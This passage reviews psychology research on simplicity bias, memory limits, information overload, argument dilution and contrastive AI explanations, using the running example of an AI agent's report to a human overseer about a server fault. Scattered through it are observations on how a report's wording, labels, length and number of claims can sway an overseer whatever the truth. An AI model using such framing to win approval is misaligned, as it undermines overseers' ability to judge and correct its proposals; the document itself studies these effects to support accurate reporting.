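| Base rate of each cause | Reading | One cause (A) | Two causes (B and C) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Agnostic | 20% | 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% | 5 to 1 |
| 20% | Atheist | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% | 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.2% | 4 to 1 |
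| 80% | Agnostic | 80% | 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% | 5 to 4 |
| 80% | Atheist | 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 3.2% | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 12.8% | 1 to 4 |

On the agnostic reading, the ratio is 1/p, which never falls below 1, so the single cause is never the less probable explanation. On the atheist reading, it is (1 − p)/p, which falls below 1 when each cause is present more than half the time. This happens because a common cause is unlikely to be absent, and "only A" requires two causes to be absent while "only B and C" requires one.

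An overseer who has to approve a repair needs the atheist reading, because a new controller fixes both faults only if the cable and driver are sound. By the company's figures, both are sound in 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of machines with a failing controller. If 80% of machines had a worn cable and 80% a faulty driver, both would be sound in only 4%.

In their first study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked 291 American adults about puzzles such as a museum's old clocks, which may run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, worn gears make a clock run slow, and a winding malfunction makes it skip hours. Each cause had a base rate of 20% in some puzzles and 80% in others, and a picture showed how many of 100 clocks had each one. The answers used the atheist reading, which explicitly rules out the other causes, as in "misplaced spring-plugs (not worn gears or a winding malfunction)".

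People compared the two explanations on a scale from −5 to 5, where positive numbers here mean the single cause seemed likelier. Someone who took the absences into account would favour the single cause when causes were rare and would favour the pair just as strongly when causes were common. The average was 1.84 for rare causes and 1.13 for common ones, so people still favoured the single cause when causes were common, even though the pair was then four times as probable. Among the 96 people whose patterns the researchers could classify, 43% gave answers that fit the agnostic reading and 14% gave answers that fit the atheist reading.

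The question might have misled some people into rating how much effect each cause had, since one cause that produces two effects can seem more powerful. But the bias remained in a supplementary study in which the researchers dropped the causal wording and had people rate all eight combinations of present and absent causes.

The second study was designed to make the absences harder to ignore. In it, 389 adults read puzzles such as one about three factory machines that need oil. In one version, Machine A takes both mineral and synthetic oil, B takes mineral oil and C takes synthetic, and one day the factory used both kinds. Refilling all three machines would also use both kinds, so someone who thinks A was refilled can ignore B and C. In the other version, A takes four ounces, B and C take two each, and the factory used exactly four ounces. Refilling all three would use eight, so A can explain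 the four ounces only if neither B nor C was refilled.

When refills were common, preference for the single machine averaged 1.67 in versions where the absences made no difference and 0.72 in versions where they did. The share of people with an atheist pattern rose from 16% to 34%, but 52% still had an agnostic one.

In the third study, 302 adults read puzzles about machines. Some read that each machine was either on or off, and others that it was in either high-power or low-power mode. In high-power mode, A uses 100 watts and B and C use 50 each, while in low-power mode they use 10, 5 and 5. A total of 110 watts means that either A alone or both B and C are in high-power mode. When high-power mode was common, people who read about two modes correctly favoured B and C by 1.89 points, about as strongly as they favoured A when high-power mode was rare. People who read about machines being on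 or off favoured B and C by only 0.90 points, which could be due to chance.

In the version with two modes, both explanations describe three machines doing something, so neither is simpler. That supports the idea that people overlook absent causes, and it suggests that describing the absence as a state of its own could help. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the on/off puzzles worked much like the four-ounce one, yet people leaned slightly towards the single machine in one study and slightly towards the pair in the other.

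### What people use simplicity for

Ignoring absent causes probably doesn't fully explain the preference. In *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo asked people who weren't given base rates to estimate each part of Bayes' rule for the alien diseases. On average, people gave the single disease a prior probability of 33% and the pair 23%. They also thought the single disease was more likely to produce both symptoms, at 81% against 66%. But when the researchers adjusted for these estimates, 27 points of the 36-point preference remained, so most of it didn't come from beliefs about how common the diseases were or how well they fitted the symptoms. People seem to have treated simplicity as a direct sign that an explanation was true, rather than calculating its probability from those beliefs.

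*Re-Evaluating the Role of Simplicity in Explanation Evaluations* disputes part of this. In its experiments, people showed no simplicity bias in their prior probabilities, and mathematical errors even made those probabilities favour the complex explanation. A simplicity bias sometimes appeared in their final judgements, but it disappeared when the researchers described the complex explanation more accessibly or when people had seen several similar puzzles, although the number of causes stayed the same. People may therefore prefer explanations that are easy to understand, which usually, but not always, have few causes. If so, an overseer who had already read fifty reports on slow servers might have little or no preference for simplicity, and experiments that show each person three unfamiliar diseases once would exaggerate that preference.

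Claudia Sehl, Stephanie Denison and Ori Friedman propose instead that people like simple explanations for the same reason they like getting things done efficiently. According to Neuroscience News' *Why We're Wired to Love Simple Solutions*, they ran seven experiments with 2,820 people. Each person learned of a simple and a complex method for producing an outcome. Some judged which method was the more appealing explanation of why the outcome happened, and others judged which was the more appealing way to make it happen.

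People showed much the same pattern in both kinds of judgement. They preferred the simple method when they had no statistics, but the preference often shrank and reversed when they learned how reliable or widespread the causes were. Temple Law School's *BRAIN LESSONS* quotes the researchers' reasoning that the goal of an explanation is to describe what caused an outcome, "so it is more efficient to invoke fewer causal factors".

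If they are right, simplicity could count twice in favour of the agent's proposal, because blaming the controller is the simpler diagnosis and replacing it is the simpler repair, with one part to change instead of two things to fix. But efficiency can only be a reason to favour the repair, since a cause is no more likely to be present because it is quicker to describe. Even for the repair, counting steps is misleading, because replacing the controller takes six hours and the two fixes together take half an hour.

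*Simplicity is Used to Promote Accuracy (vs. Efficiency) in Explanation Evaluations* reports that people rely on simplicity more when they aim for accuracy than when they aim for efficiency. Across two studies, 766 people compared one-cause and two-cause explanations with one of these goals. They generally combined simplicity with what they knew about probabilities, and those who used it judged more slowly and more accurately. Efficiency here means saving the judge's own effort, so the result doesn't contradict Sehl and colleagues, who were interested in the efficiency of the method. The result does make it less likely that rushing an overseer would by itself strengthen the preference for simplicity.

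### Events that seem to need more explaining

People often rate fuller explanations higher when they know about the subject. Zemla, Sloman and colleagues took explanations from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for plain answers. Improbable Research's *People’s preferences for complex explanations (new study)* (2017) reports that answers rated as more complex also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.49, although the researchers had expected simpler answers to do better. The reported p-value of .03 implies a sample of only about 20 answers, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The complex answers may also have come from people who knew more.

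*Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020) describes a more controlled test by the same group. Participants read questions such as why China's population wasn't falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. One answer was that ethnic minorities and rural people were exempt. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred a third answer that combined the two.

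The combined answer can't be more probable than either of its parts, because it is true only if both are. But the preference needn't be a mistake. A population is the sum of many influences, and one exemption may be too small to account for the whole trend. Similarly, if a worn cable accounted for only a third of the server's delay, an overseer would be right to ask what caused the rest.

Lim and Oppenheimer think people want an explanation to match the complexity of the event. They had 286 people read short stories, such as one about an invented university having a great year. Some read only that the university had entered a top-twenty ranking. Others also read that 90% of its graduating students would have a job or a place at graduate school, and that its new students had excellent grades. On a scale from 1 to 9, people expected a satisfying explanation to have a complexity of 4.95 when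 the story gave one detail and 5.59 when it gave three.

To check whether people had expected longer explanations simply because the stories were longer, the researchers gave another 253 people stories with two details each, and varied whether the details were all good, all bad or mixed. People expected a more complex explanation for the mixed stories (5.67) than for the others (5.15). This difference and the earlier one are both modest, roughly a quarter to a third of the spread between individuals.

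"Complexity" in these studies is a reader's impression, and it has little to do with the number of causes. When 201 people wrote explanations, they used an average of 31 words for stories with three details and 26 for stories with one, but gave almost the same number of causes (1.29 and 1.26). The researchers then showed some of these explanations to 523 other people. Each extra point of rated complexity raised satisfaction by 0.52 points for the three-detail stories and 0.24 for the one-detail stories. The more complex explanations mostly described the same one or two causes in more detail.

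These results are therefore compatible with a preference for few causes. An overseer who finds "the controller is failing" not detailed enough for a complicated incident may want to know more about the controller, and might be satisfied by a longer account of the wrong cause.

In their review of earlier research, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo cite a 2023 paper by Zemla and colleagues, which found that people had a weaker preference for explanations with fewer causes, or a stronger preference for those with more, when the explanations described how the causes worked. An explanation with more causes can describe more mechanisms, which can give readers a greater sense of understanding.

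The preference also depends on how the causes combine. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested the arrangement in the server example, which has two separate effects, and two arrangements with a single effect. When the two causes could produce the effect only together, as when heavy traffic slows a service only if its memory is also full, people had only a modest preference for the explanation with one cause. When either cause was enough by itself, they preferred the explanation with both. This preference for complexity sometimes reversed when people also received matching base rates and likelihoods for the two explanations, so some of it probably came from guesses about those numbers when they were missing.

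### When causes work only some of the time

Johnson and colleagues explain both tendencies with two rules of thumb. People take simplicity as a sign that an explanation has a high prior probability, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence. In their first study, they recruited 80 people to read about invented diseases of elves and other creatures. Those who judged prior probability favoured one disease over two by 2.19 points on a scale from −5 to 5. Those who judged which patient was more likely to develop both symptoms favoured the patient with two diseases by 1.41 points.

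Complexity can be a fair cue to fit. Suppose a worn cable slows the service 60% of the time, and so, independently, does an overloaded network switch. (The numbers are invented.) A machine with only the worn cable has a 60% chance of being slow, while a machine with both problems has a chance of 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. But the better fit may not make up for the lower prior. If 10% of machines have an overloaded switch, then among machines with a worn cable the comparison is:

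only the cable: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

cable and switch: 0.1 × 0.84 = 0.084

Given that the service is slow, "only the cable" is more than six times as probable as "cable and switch". "Cable and switch" becomes more probable only when more than about 42% of machines have an overloaded switch.

The elves' diseases don't combine in this way, so the belief that two diseases fit better is harder to defend in their case. If each disease causes each of its symptoms 70% of the time, independently, one disease produces both symptoms 49% of the time, and so do two diseases that cause one symptom each. If the single disease tends to produce its symptoms together, it produces both more than 49% of the time. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's participants did think the single disease fitted better. In a supplementary study, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo reproduced both this result and the opposite one, and they attribute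 the difference to what each puzzle implies about independence. People's use of complexity as a cue to fit therefore seems to depend on wording more than their use of simplicity as a cue to truth does.

Johnson and colleagues predicted that people would prefer simple explanations less strongly when causes are unreliable, because fit isn't in question when causes always produce their effects. They tested this with another 80 people. When diseases always caused their symptoms, people favoured the single disease by 3.81 points. When each of the two diseases caused its symptom 90% of the time, and the single disease worked 80% of the time to keep the fit about equal, they favoured it by 3.00. When the rates were 70% for each of the two diseases and 50% for the single disease, the preference was 2.48, about a third weaker than when causes were reliable but not reversed.

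People's expectations also vary with the subject matter. In two further studies, Johnson and colleagues used 12 puzzles about physical systems (such as ultraviolet waves), living things, artefacts (such as robots and clocks) and social groups (such as volleyball teams). In the table, positive numbers show a preference for the single cause and negative numbers show a preference for the pair.

| Subject | Prior probability | Fit to the evidence | Overall, causes always work | Overall, causes work 80–90% of the time |
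|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 1.11 | −0.10 | 2.76 | 2.15 |
| Biological | 0.90 | −0.29 | 2.59 | 2.15 |
| Artefacts | 0.75 | −0.75 | 2.32 | 1.81 |
| Social | −0.08 | −1.00 | 1.81 | 1.22 |

For social groups, people judged one cause and two causes about equally probable beforehand, but thought two causes fitted the evidence better. Together, those judgements should have led them to prefer two causes overall, but they preferred one. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the exact percentages in the overall task discouraged people from taking complexity as a sign of better fit. Neither unreliable causes nor a social setting reversed the preference for simpler explanations in these puzzles.

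### How the wording of a report could favour either side

None of these experiments used a report from an AI system, so applying their results to one is an inference. The agent's message about the controller has most of the features that should strengthen a preference for simple explanations. It explains two separate faults in a machine with one cause, treats that cause as certain to produce them, and mentions no other component.

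Shimojo and colleagues' results suggested that calling the controller "the simplest explanation" could make this worse, and *The Allure of Simplicity* provides direct evidence. In its experiments, which involved 1,312 people, just labeling an explanation "simplest" could bias choices beyond what the base rates justified. Labels such as "most complex" and "most unifying" had no consistent effect. People resisted the label better when the explanations were more familiar and less mathematical, so an engineer might be less susceptible than a manager who has never worked on server hardware.

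The agent could make the absences visible by reporting them as findings. It could write "The controller failed its test, the cable carried a full load without errors and the driver is the correct version", which gives the state of each part, much as the puzzles with two power modes did. "The controller is failing" on its own invites the agnostic reading. Reporting the absences would also require the agent to run the tests. If it hadn't checked the cable, it would have to write "I have not tested the cable", and the overseer would know what to ask for.

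Other features should make the overseer favour an explanation with several causes. The report might open with a long account of the incident, in which the service slowed, records disappeared, some orders went out twice and the morning shift noticed nothing wrong. It might then blame a hurried technician, poor communication between two teams and an update that sometimes fails. The event would now seem complicated, the causes would be partly social and unreliable, and the report would describe in detail how each contributed. An overseer might find this more convincing than a single failed part, even if the agent had no evidence that the teams had communicated badly.

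The agent can't avoid all of these influences, because some incidents are complicated and some causes are social, but it can avoid presenting one explanation more favorably than another. Added detail can make a two-cause diagnosis more appealing whether it is right or wrong, so an agent that describes how a worn cable slows the service should describe just as fully how a failing controller would slow it.

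## How many considerations a person can weigh at once

A report that describes both diagnoses equally fully still leaves the overseer a lot to weigh. The idea that people can weigh only a few reasons at once combines three separate limits: how many items a person can hold in mind, how many they can relate to each other, and how many actually influence their judgement. The first two are easy to confuse because researchers have put both at roughly four. A written report greatly eases the first limit but does little to ease the other two.

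### Seven digits or four chunks

The most famous number in this field, seven, comes from *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* by the psychologist George Miller (1956) (not the Miller who reviewed the research on explanation). People can repeat about seven decimal digits after hearing them once, and George Miller wanted to know whether the limit was on the number of items or the amount of information in them.

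In an experiment by Hayes, people's memory was limited mostly by the number of items, whatever each contained. They remembered about nine binary digits, which carry one bit of information each, and about five words drawn at random from a list of 1,000, which carry about 10 bits each. Seven decimal digits carry about 23 bits, at about 3.3 bits each. If memory held a fixed 23 bits, people would have remembered about 23 binary digits but only two or three of the words.

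George Miller called these items chunks, meaning groups of items that memory handles as one unit. Gilchrist (2015), in *How should we measure chunks?*, gives the example of the letters AWOLNASAMIA, which are hard to remember as 11 letters but easy as AWOL, NASA and MIA. The psychologist Sidney Smith trained himself to group binary digits in a similar way. He replaced each group of three digits with a number from 0 to 7, so 101000100111001110 becomes 504716. Smith could remember 12 of these numbers, or 36 binary digits, and with longer groups he reached about 40. Other people who had studied the method for only five or ten minutes gained less, probably because they lost part of the next group while still translating the last one.

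Chunking is one reason experts can hold more in mind than novices. A beginner learning Morse code hears separate dots and dashes, while a practised operator hears letters, then words, then whole phrases. To an engineer, "failing controller" may be one chunk that includes the symptoms, the repair and the six-hour outage, while a manager would have to remember each of these separately. Counting the considerations in a report therefore doesn't show how much a particular reader has to hold in mind.

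Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, argues that people can hold three to five chunks in short-term memory, and treats George Miller's figure of seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device. Miller himself suspected that the recurring sevens were "a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence". People can remember more than three to five chunks by silently repeating the items to themselves. When Chen and Cowan prevented this in experiments, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026), people remembered about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together.

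Most of these experiments used items of one kind, such as words or coloured patches, whereas a decision report mixes times, prices and risks. According to some theories, items compete in memory mainly when they are similar. If so, people might remember somewhat more of a report than these experiments suggest.

### What happens to the fifth item

Psychologists still disagree about how working memory is limited. In the slot model, memory has a fixed number of places and each holds one object. An overseer with four slots who reads eight considerations would remember only four. If memory is a resource that all the items share, the overseer might remember something about all eight, but less precisely. *The effect of fingerprint expertise on visual short-term memory* notes that people remember simple shapes better than detailed ones, which is hard to explain if every object takes one slot. According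 to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, researchers increasingly agree that attention sets the limit, but they have not agreed on how to define or measure it.

A third possibility is that people remember the facts but mix up what they belong to. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gave people lists of words and tested them on one word chosen at random. They made more errors on longer lists, mostly by choosing another word from the same list and very rarely by choosing one that hadn't been on it. An overseer making this kind of error would remember both "six hours" and "half an hour" but might attach them to the wrong repairs. That could be worse than forgetting, because someone who has forgotten a number knows to look it up.

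### When one consideration depends on another

The importance of some considerations, such as the server's backup, depends on other considerations. The table uses invented numbers to show how many records the company would lose in four situations.

| | Half-hour outage | Six-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| No backup | 2 | 24 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 |

The backup saves one record in a short outage and 23 in a long one. The difference of 22 records is a two-way interaction, which measures how much the effect of one variable depends on another. The average of 12 records saved doesn't show this difference.

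If these are weekday figures and the same subtraction gives only 4 at the weekend, the difference between 22 and 4 is a three-way interaction. To find a four-way interaction, the overseer would have to repeat the whole calculation for, say, the old and new versions of the driver, and compare the two results. If every variable has two values, each added variable doubles the number of figures, from 4 to 8, 16 and 32.

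A list of independent considerations is much easier to handle than an interaction between them, because a reader can add each one to a running total and then forget it. A rule that adds up ratings makes use of this. With an interaction, the reader has to keep the intermediate differences in mind and compare them.

*How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, by Graeme Halford and colleagues, tested how many variables people can relate at once. According to a University of Queensland press release, *How much information is too much information?* (2005), the researchers asked 30 academics to complete partial descriptions of interactions shown in bar graphs. Performance and confidence both dropped as the interactions became more complex. At four variables, participants made comments such as "Everything fell apart and I had to go back". At five, they did no better than chance. Halford concluded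 that most people can't relate more than four variables.

He went too far when he also said that we couldn't understand a world with five dimensions. Mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions, because notation lets them deal with a few variables at a time.

The graphs may also have been hard to read. A full graph of a five-way interaction has 32 bars, compared with four for a two-way interaction, so people could lose track of the bars before they started reasoning. Coleman and Elliott point out in *Disentangling cognitive from perceptual load using relational complexity* that it is difficult to tell whether cognitive or perceptual load determines performance in this task.

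The type of relation matters as well as the number of things related. Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, asked 220 students to put letters in order after reading comparisons such as "G is greater than K". The students answered from memory, without notes. They averaged 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. Four letters were presumably easy because the students could build the order one comparison at a time.

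Ranking four repairs by price is easy, but working out how four features of one repair affect one another may be close to impossible without notes. Twelve considerations form 66 pairs and 220 sets of three that could interact, and nobody approving a repair will check them all. Most of these combinations probably don't interact, but the overseer may not know which ones do.

An agent can help by doing the comparison and reporting the result: "Because there is a backup, a long outage would lose no more records than a short one." That sentence replaces four numbers and two subtractions. Stating the joint probability of the worn cable and faulty driver helps in the same way. But the overseer then has to trust the agent's calculation or check it.

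### The considerations that change a judgement

People can read and remember a fact without letting it affect their decision. To measure a fact's influence, researchers ask someone to judge many cases, then find the weighted sum of the facts that best reproduces those judgements. This is the kind of formula Dawes studied, except that it predicts the person's judgements instead of the outcome. Such studies have generally found that a few dominant facts account for most of a person's judgements, and that people think they use more of the information than they do.

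Suppose an overseer judges 100 repairs and says that four considerations mattered equally. If a formula using only time offline and price predicts those judgements almost perfectly, the overseer seems to be mistaken.

But the formula could be misleading, because the considerations may be correlated. Long repairs also tend to be expensive. If the overseer really did add four considerations with equal weight, and each pair had a correlation of 0.5, the correlation between the sum of just two of them and the overseer's judgements would be:

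5 / √(10 × 3) = 0.91

The two-item formula would account for 83% of the variation in the judgements, although the overseer had used all four items. If the items were unrelated, the correlation would be 2 / √(4 × 2), or 0.71, and the formula would account for only 50%. A short formula that fits well is therefore weak evidence that a person used only a few items, unless the researchers made sure the items varied independently. That may require unusual cases, such as a cheap part that takes a week to fit.

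### More information and more confidence

A more direct test is to give people extra information and see whether their judgements improve. Paul Slovic described a study of this kind, then still under way, in *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*, a 1973 talk to finance researchers. *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020), a post on an investors' blog, reprints the relevant passage.

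One study tested eight expert horse-race handicappers, who predict how horses will finish. From a list of 88 variables about the horses' past performances, each handicapper chose the five they would most want to have, then the 10, 20 and 40. They then ranked horses using each amount of information. On average, they were as accurate with five variables as with 40, but all eight became more confident as the information increased. Three became less accurate, two improved and three stayed about the same.

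The experts also judged some races twice, and their rankings changed more between attempts when they had more information. This inconsistency could explain why accuracy didn't improve. If it is random, a judge's accuracy, measured as a correlation with the outcome, equals the accuracy of their underlying method multiplied by the square root of the correlation between their repeated judgements. Suppose 40 variables allow a slightly better method but make the judge less consistent (the numbers are invented):

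five variables: 0.50 × √0.90 = 0.47

40 variables: 0.55 × √0.75 = 0.48

Nearly all the benefit of the extra information disappears. A formula would have kept it, since a formula gives the same answer every time.

Another explanation is that the handicappers picked the best five variables first, and the other 35 added little. They chose their own five, but an agent writing a decision report usually chooses the facts for the overseer. The agent that blamed the controller chose badly, and its report was short because it left out the base rates. Slovic's result supports short reports only when whoever selects the facts knows which ones matter.

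Tsai, Klayman and Hastie (2008), in *Effects of amount of information on judgment accuracy and confidence*, found in three studies that additional information raised confidence more than accuracy. In one study, experts on college football predicted the results of games, according to The Health Care Blog's *More information makes you more confident if not more accurate* (2011). The post describes confidence as rising even when accuracy doesn't, but the paper's summary leaves room for some improvement in accuracy. Tsai and colleagues suggest that people don't allow for the limits on their ability to use the information. Oskamp found much the same pattern in a 1965 experiment.

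Even a small mismatch between confidence and accuracy could change what an overseer approves. Suppose a company tells its overseers to approve a repair only if they are at least 80% sure of the diagnosis. After reading five facts, an overseer is 70% sure and right 70% of the time, so they ask for more. After reading 20, they are 85% sure and approve the repair, but they are right only 72% of the time.

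Some information makes judgements worse. *The illusion of knowledge* (2007) describes a betting experiment in which sports fans won less money when they knew the names of the teams, though they believed the names helped. Similarly, an engineer who once had trouble with a brand of controller might make a worse judgement after seeing the brand name.

More information doesn't always make people more overconfident, though. In a 1986 experiment on estimating quantities, people with more information made more accurate predictions and also gave wider ranges, so their overconfidence fell. This is possibly because giving a range, unlike picking a winner, makes people think about how wrong they could be. An overseer who only has to click "approve" is more like someone picking a winner than someone giving a range.

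### Weak reasons beside strong ones

Extra facts can also weaken the effect of the important ones, as happened when people predicted a student's grades. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley had already named this effect in *The Dilution Effect* (1981).

An irrelevant fact should leave a prediction unchanged, and a weak but relevant one should strengthen it slightly. Suppose an overseer thinks the controller is as likely to be at fault as not. The controller then fails a test, and this result is eight times as probable if it is at fault. It is also running a little warm, which is one and a half times as probable if it is at fault. If the two facts are independent, their ratios multiply:

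failed test alone: 8 to 1, or 89%

failed test and warm controller: 8 × 1.5 = 12 to 1, or 92%

But someone who averages the strengths of the two reasons instead of combining them would get odds of √(8 × 1.5), or about 3.5 to 1, which is a probability of 78%. The extra evidence against the controller would make that person less inclined to blame it.

Averaging can also make a danger look smaller. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, found that people judged a drug's overall side effects as less severe when they read about both serious and minor ones than when they read about only the serious ones. An agent that disclosed every drawback of replacing the controller, listing a six-hour outage alongside some paperwork and a noisy fan, might make the replacement seem less risky than if it had listed only the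 outage.

Dilution seems to conflict with the finding that more information makes people more confident. This may be because the handicappers got facts they had asked for, while the people in the dilution experiments got irrelevant or minor ones. If so, padding a report with trivia would make overseers hesitate, while impressive technical details would make them overconfident. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of information.

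### Why three claims can persuade better than four

In advertising research, Suzanne Shu and Kurt Carlson studied how many positive claims about a product leave the best impression. According to their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Make three claims when trying to persuade* (2014), impressions improved as the number of claims rose to three, but a fourth made people sceptical of all of them.

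The peak at three claims probably doesn't come from a memory limit, because it appeared only when the source had a motive to persuade. If people couldn't keep four claims in mind, the peak should have appeared whatever the motive. *When the "Charm of Three" Fades* (2022) reproduced the effect, but only among people who weren't forming mental images of what the advertisement described.

More arguments usually persuade people better, according to Tormala and Petty (2007), and even many bad arguments can persuade someone who isn't thinking carefully. *Fifteen Reasons You Should Read This Paper* (2025) suggests that results differ because giving many arguments makes a source seem more expert but also more intent on persuading.

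The effect on an overseer would therefore depend on how they see the agent. If it seems to be pushing its own proposal, a fourth reason could backfire. If it seems to be a neutral analyst, a long list may look thorough, and a tired overseer might approve the repair because the list is long. Neither response depends on whether the diagnosis is right, so Shu and Carlson's result is no reason to give overseers three considerations. Three good-sounding claims about the controller would be persuasive even if the fault were in the cable and driver.

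### From memory to the written page

People in a memory test have to recall a list they can no longer see, but an overseer who forgets the price of the controller can look it up in the decision report. Cowan's estimate is therefore not a reason to limit a report to four considerations. It also doesn't justify the assumption, used earlier to argue for short reports, that a reader takes in only four items out of twelve. That assumption needs evidence about how people read reports.

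Overseers still need memory for anything that isn't in front of them, such as the agent's earlier actions or the exact wording of the original instructions. They also need it within a long report. If the outage time for one repair is on page one and the time for the other is on page six, the overseer has to remember the first number while looking for the second, and could make the kind of mix-up that Oberauer found. Putting both times in one table row avoids this.

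Rereading helps less with relating considerations. Halford's participants had the graphs in front of them, so forgetting the bars doesn't fully explain their difficulty. A reader who looks at the graph again sees the same numbers but still has to do the subtractions. Writing down each intermediate result would help, because the reader would then compare only two numbers at a time. That takes time, though, and Halford thought the problem would be worst when people are under time pressure or face unusual combinations of circumstances. He warned that they may then switch to a simpler version of the task without taking everything into account. An overseer who did this might compare the two repairs on price alone without feeling confused.

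Available information may not influence a decision either. The handicappers had every variable they had asked for, and on average the extra ones made them no more accurate. But horse races depend partly on luck, and no single figure is enough to predict the winner, whereas one figure is nearly enough to diagnose the server problem. Adding a figure like that makes the report longer but can help a great deal, as it did when Lombrozo told students how many aliens had both diseases.

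## Whether short or contrastive reports make people overconfident

Adding a decisive figure to a report helps only if it makes readers surer of the right diagnosis than of the wrong one. Researchers who study AI explanations check for this in two ways. Some ask people how confident they are and compare their confidence in correct and incorrect judgements. Others count how often people accept wrong advice.

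A rise in average confidence doesn't show much by itself. Suppose an overseer judges five diagnoses, getting three right with confidence of 90%, 80% and 60%, and two wrong with confidence of 70% and 50%. There are six ways to pair a right judgement with a wrong one, and in five of them the right one has the higher confidence. Researchers call this share, here 5/6 or 0.83, the AUC (area under the curve). An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence doesn't help distinguish right judgements from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means that every right judgement has higher confidence than every wrong one. If a more impressive report added ten points to all five ratings, the AUC would stay at 0.83, but average confidence would rise from 70% to 80% while accuracy stayed at 60%.

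If overseers accept wrong advice less often, that doesn't show much by itself either, because a report full of warnings could make them refuse good repairs as well as bad ones.

Few studies vary brevity and contrast separately. An explanation that cites only the differences between two options is usually shorter than one that lists every advantage, and one that argues both sides is usually longer. So it is often unclear whether length or content changed people's judgements.

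### Comparing the choice with one alternative

Buçinca and colleagues asked 628 people to choose the best of seven exercises for each of several fictional characters. One of them, Natalie, is 62, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor group activities. The AI suggested pilates. The one-option explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including that it is low-intensity and usually done in groups. The contrastive explanation compared pilates with resistance training, which many people would choose for Natalie. Its only points were that resistance training might build more muscle and that pilates would do more for her flexibility.

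Each person chose exercises for five characters without help, then for 14 with whatever help their group received, then for five more without help. The AI was right about ten of the 14. One contrastive group saw a foil from a model trained on ordinary people's choices, and another saw a random foil. In the last group, people chose first, and their own choice became the foil.

| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
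|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-option explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Contrastive, likely foil | 47% | 58% |
| Contrastive, random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Contrastive, after the person's own choice | 43% | 59% |

The first column adjusts for people's starting scores. People who saw a likely foil learned more than people who saw one-option explanations, by about a third of the spread between individuals. While they had help, their accuracy was 56%, against 58% for the one-option group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other two contrastive groups didn't clearly learn more than the one-option group.

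The second column matters more for an overseer. Contrastive explanations made almost no difference to how often people followed wrong suggestions. The experiment was large enough to rule out a large effect in either direction, but not a modest one. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion chose the best exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people who worked alone.

The experiment can't show whether contrastive explanations made people overconfident, because Buçinca and colleagues didn't ask people how sure they were of each choice. They did ask people how competent they felt, and those who saw a one-option explanation felt about as competent as those who saw a contrastive one before deciding. How competent people felt was unrelated to how much they had learned.

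The experiment also did not test the situation in the server example. Whenever the AI was wrong, the likely foil was an even worse choice, so the explanation never mentioned the best exercise. In the server example, an agent that compared the controller with the cable and driver would mention the right answer, and the overseer might then notice it.

Earlier research found that people follow wrong advice less often if they make their own choice first. That effect seems to have disappeared here. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found it especially persuasive to be told why their own choice was worse. An overseer who tells the agent "I would have tried the cable" could get the same kind of explanation.

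*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) provides some evidence that contrastive explanations can raise people's confidence. BDI agents are programs that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. In the paper's example, an agent picks up its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full answer to "why did you do that?" has six parts, including that a colleague with better coffee was out and that the agent preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee. The answer to "why your own card instead of a colleague's?" has two parts: that the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

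Winikoff found some evidence that people preferred the contrastive answers, and that these answers increased trust, perceived understanding and confidence that the system was correct. Full explanations had no clear benefit over no explanation, and in some situations they did worse. These results come closest to directly supporting the worry that short contrastive reports gain people's trust. But the contrastive answers were also shorter than the full ones, so either difference could explain the results, and higher confidence is only a problem if it also occurs when the system is wrong.

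### Arguing for and against the same claim

"Contrastive" has two meanings in research on AI explanations. In the first, an explanation starts from a settled recommendation and describes what separates it from an alternative, called the foil. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) uses the word for a pair of explanations, one giving a case that a claim is true and the other a case that it is false. This pair has no foil and includes no recommendation.

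For the server, the pair would be one paragraph with the case that the controller is failing and another with the case that it isn't. The overseer would have to decide between them, much as they would with Miller's evaluative AI.

Si and colleagues gave 80 people 20 claims each to judge true or false. Half the claims were true, and their writers had tried to make them hard to judge. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. In the table, the AI is "right" if its one-sided explanation reached the correct verdict.

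| What people saw with the claim | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| The AI's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Verdict, explanation and passages | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for and against, no verdict | 73% | 56% |

People who saw the AI's verdict and explanation sided with it in 65% of the cases where it was wrong. When people saw arguments on both sides, wrong answers in those cases fell by 21 points to 44%, but accuracy where the AI was right also fell, by 14 points. The two methods would therefore do equally well if the AI were right 60% of the time. It was right about 78% of the claims, which favours the one-sided explanation.

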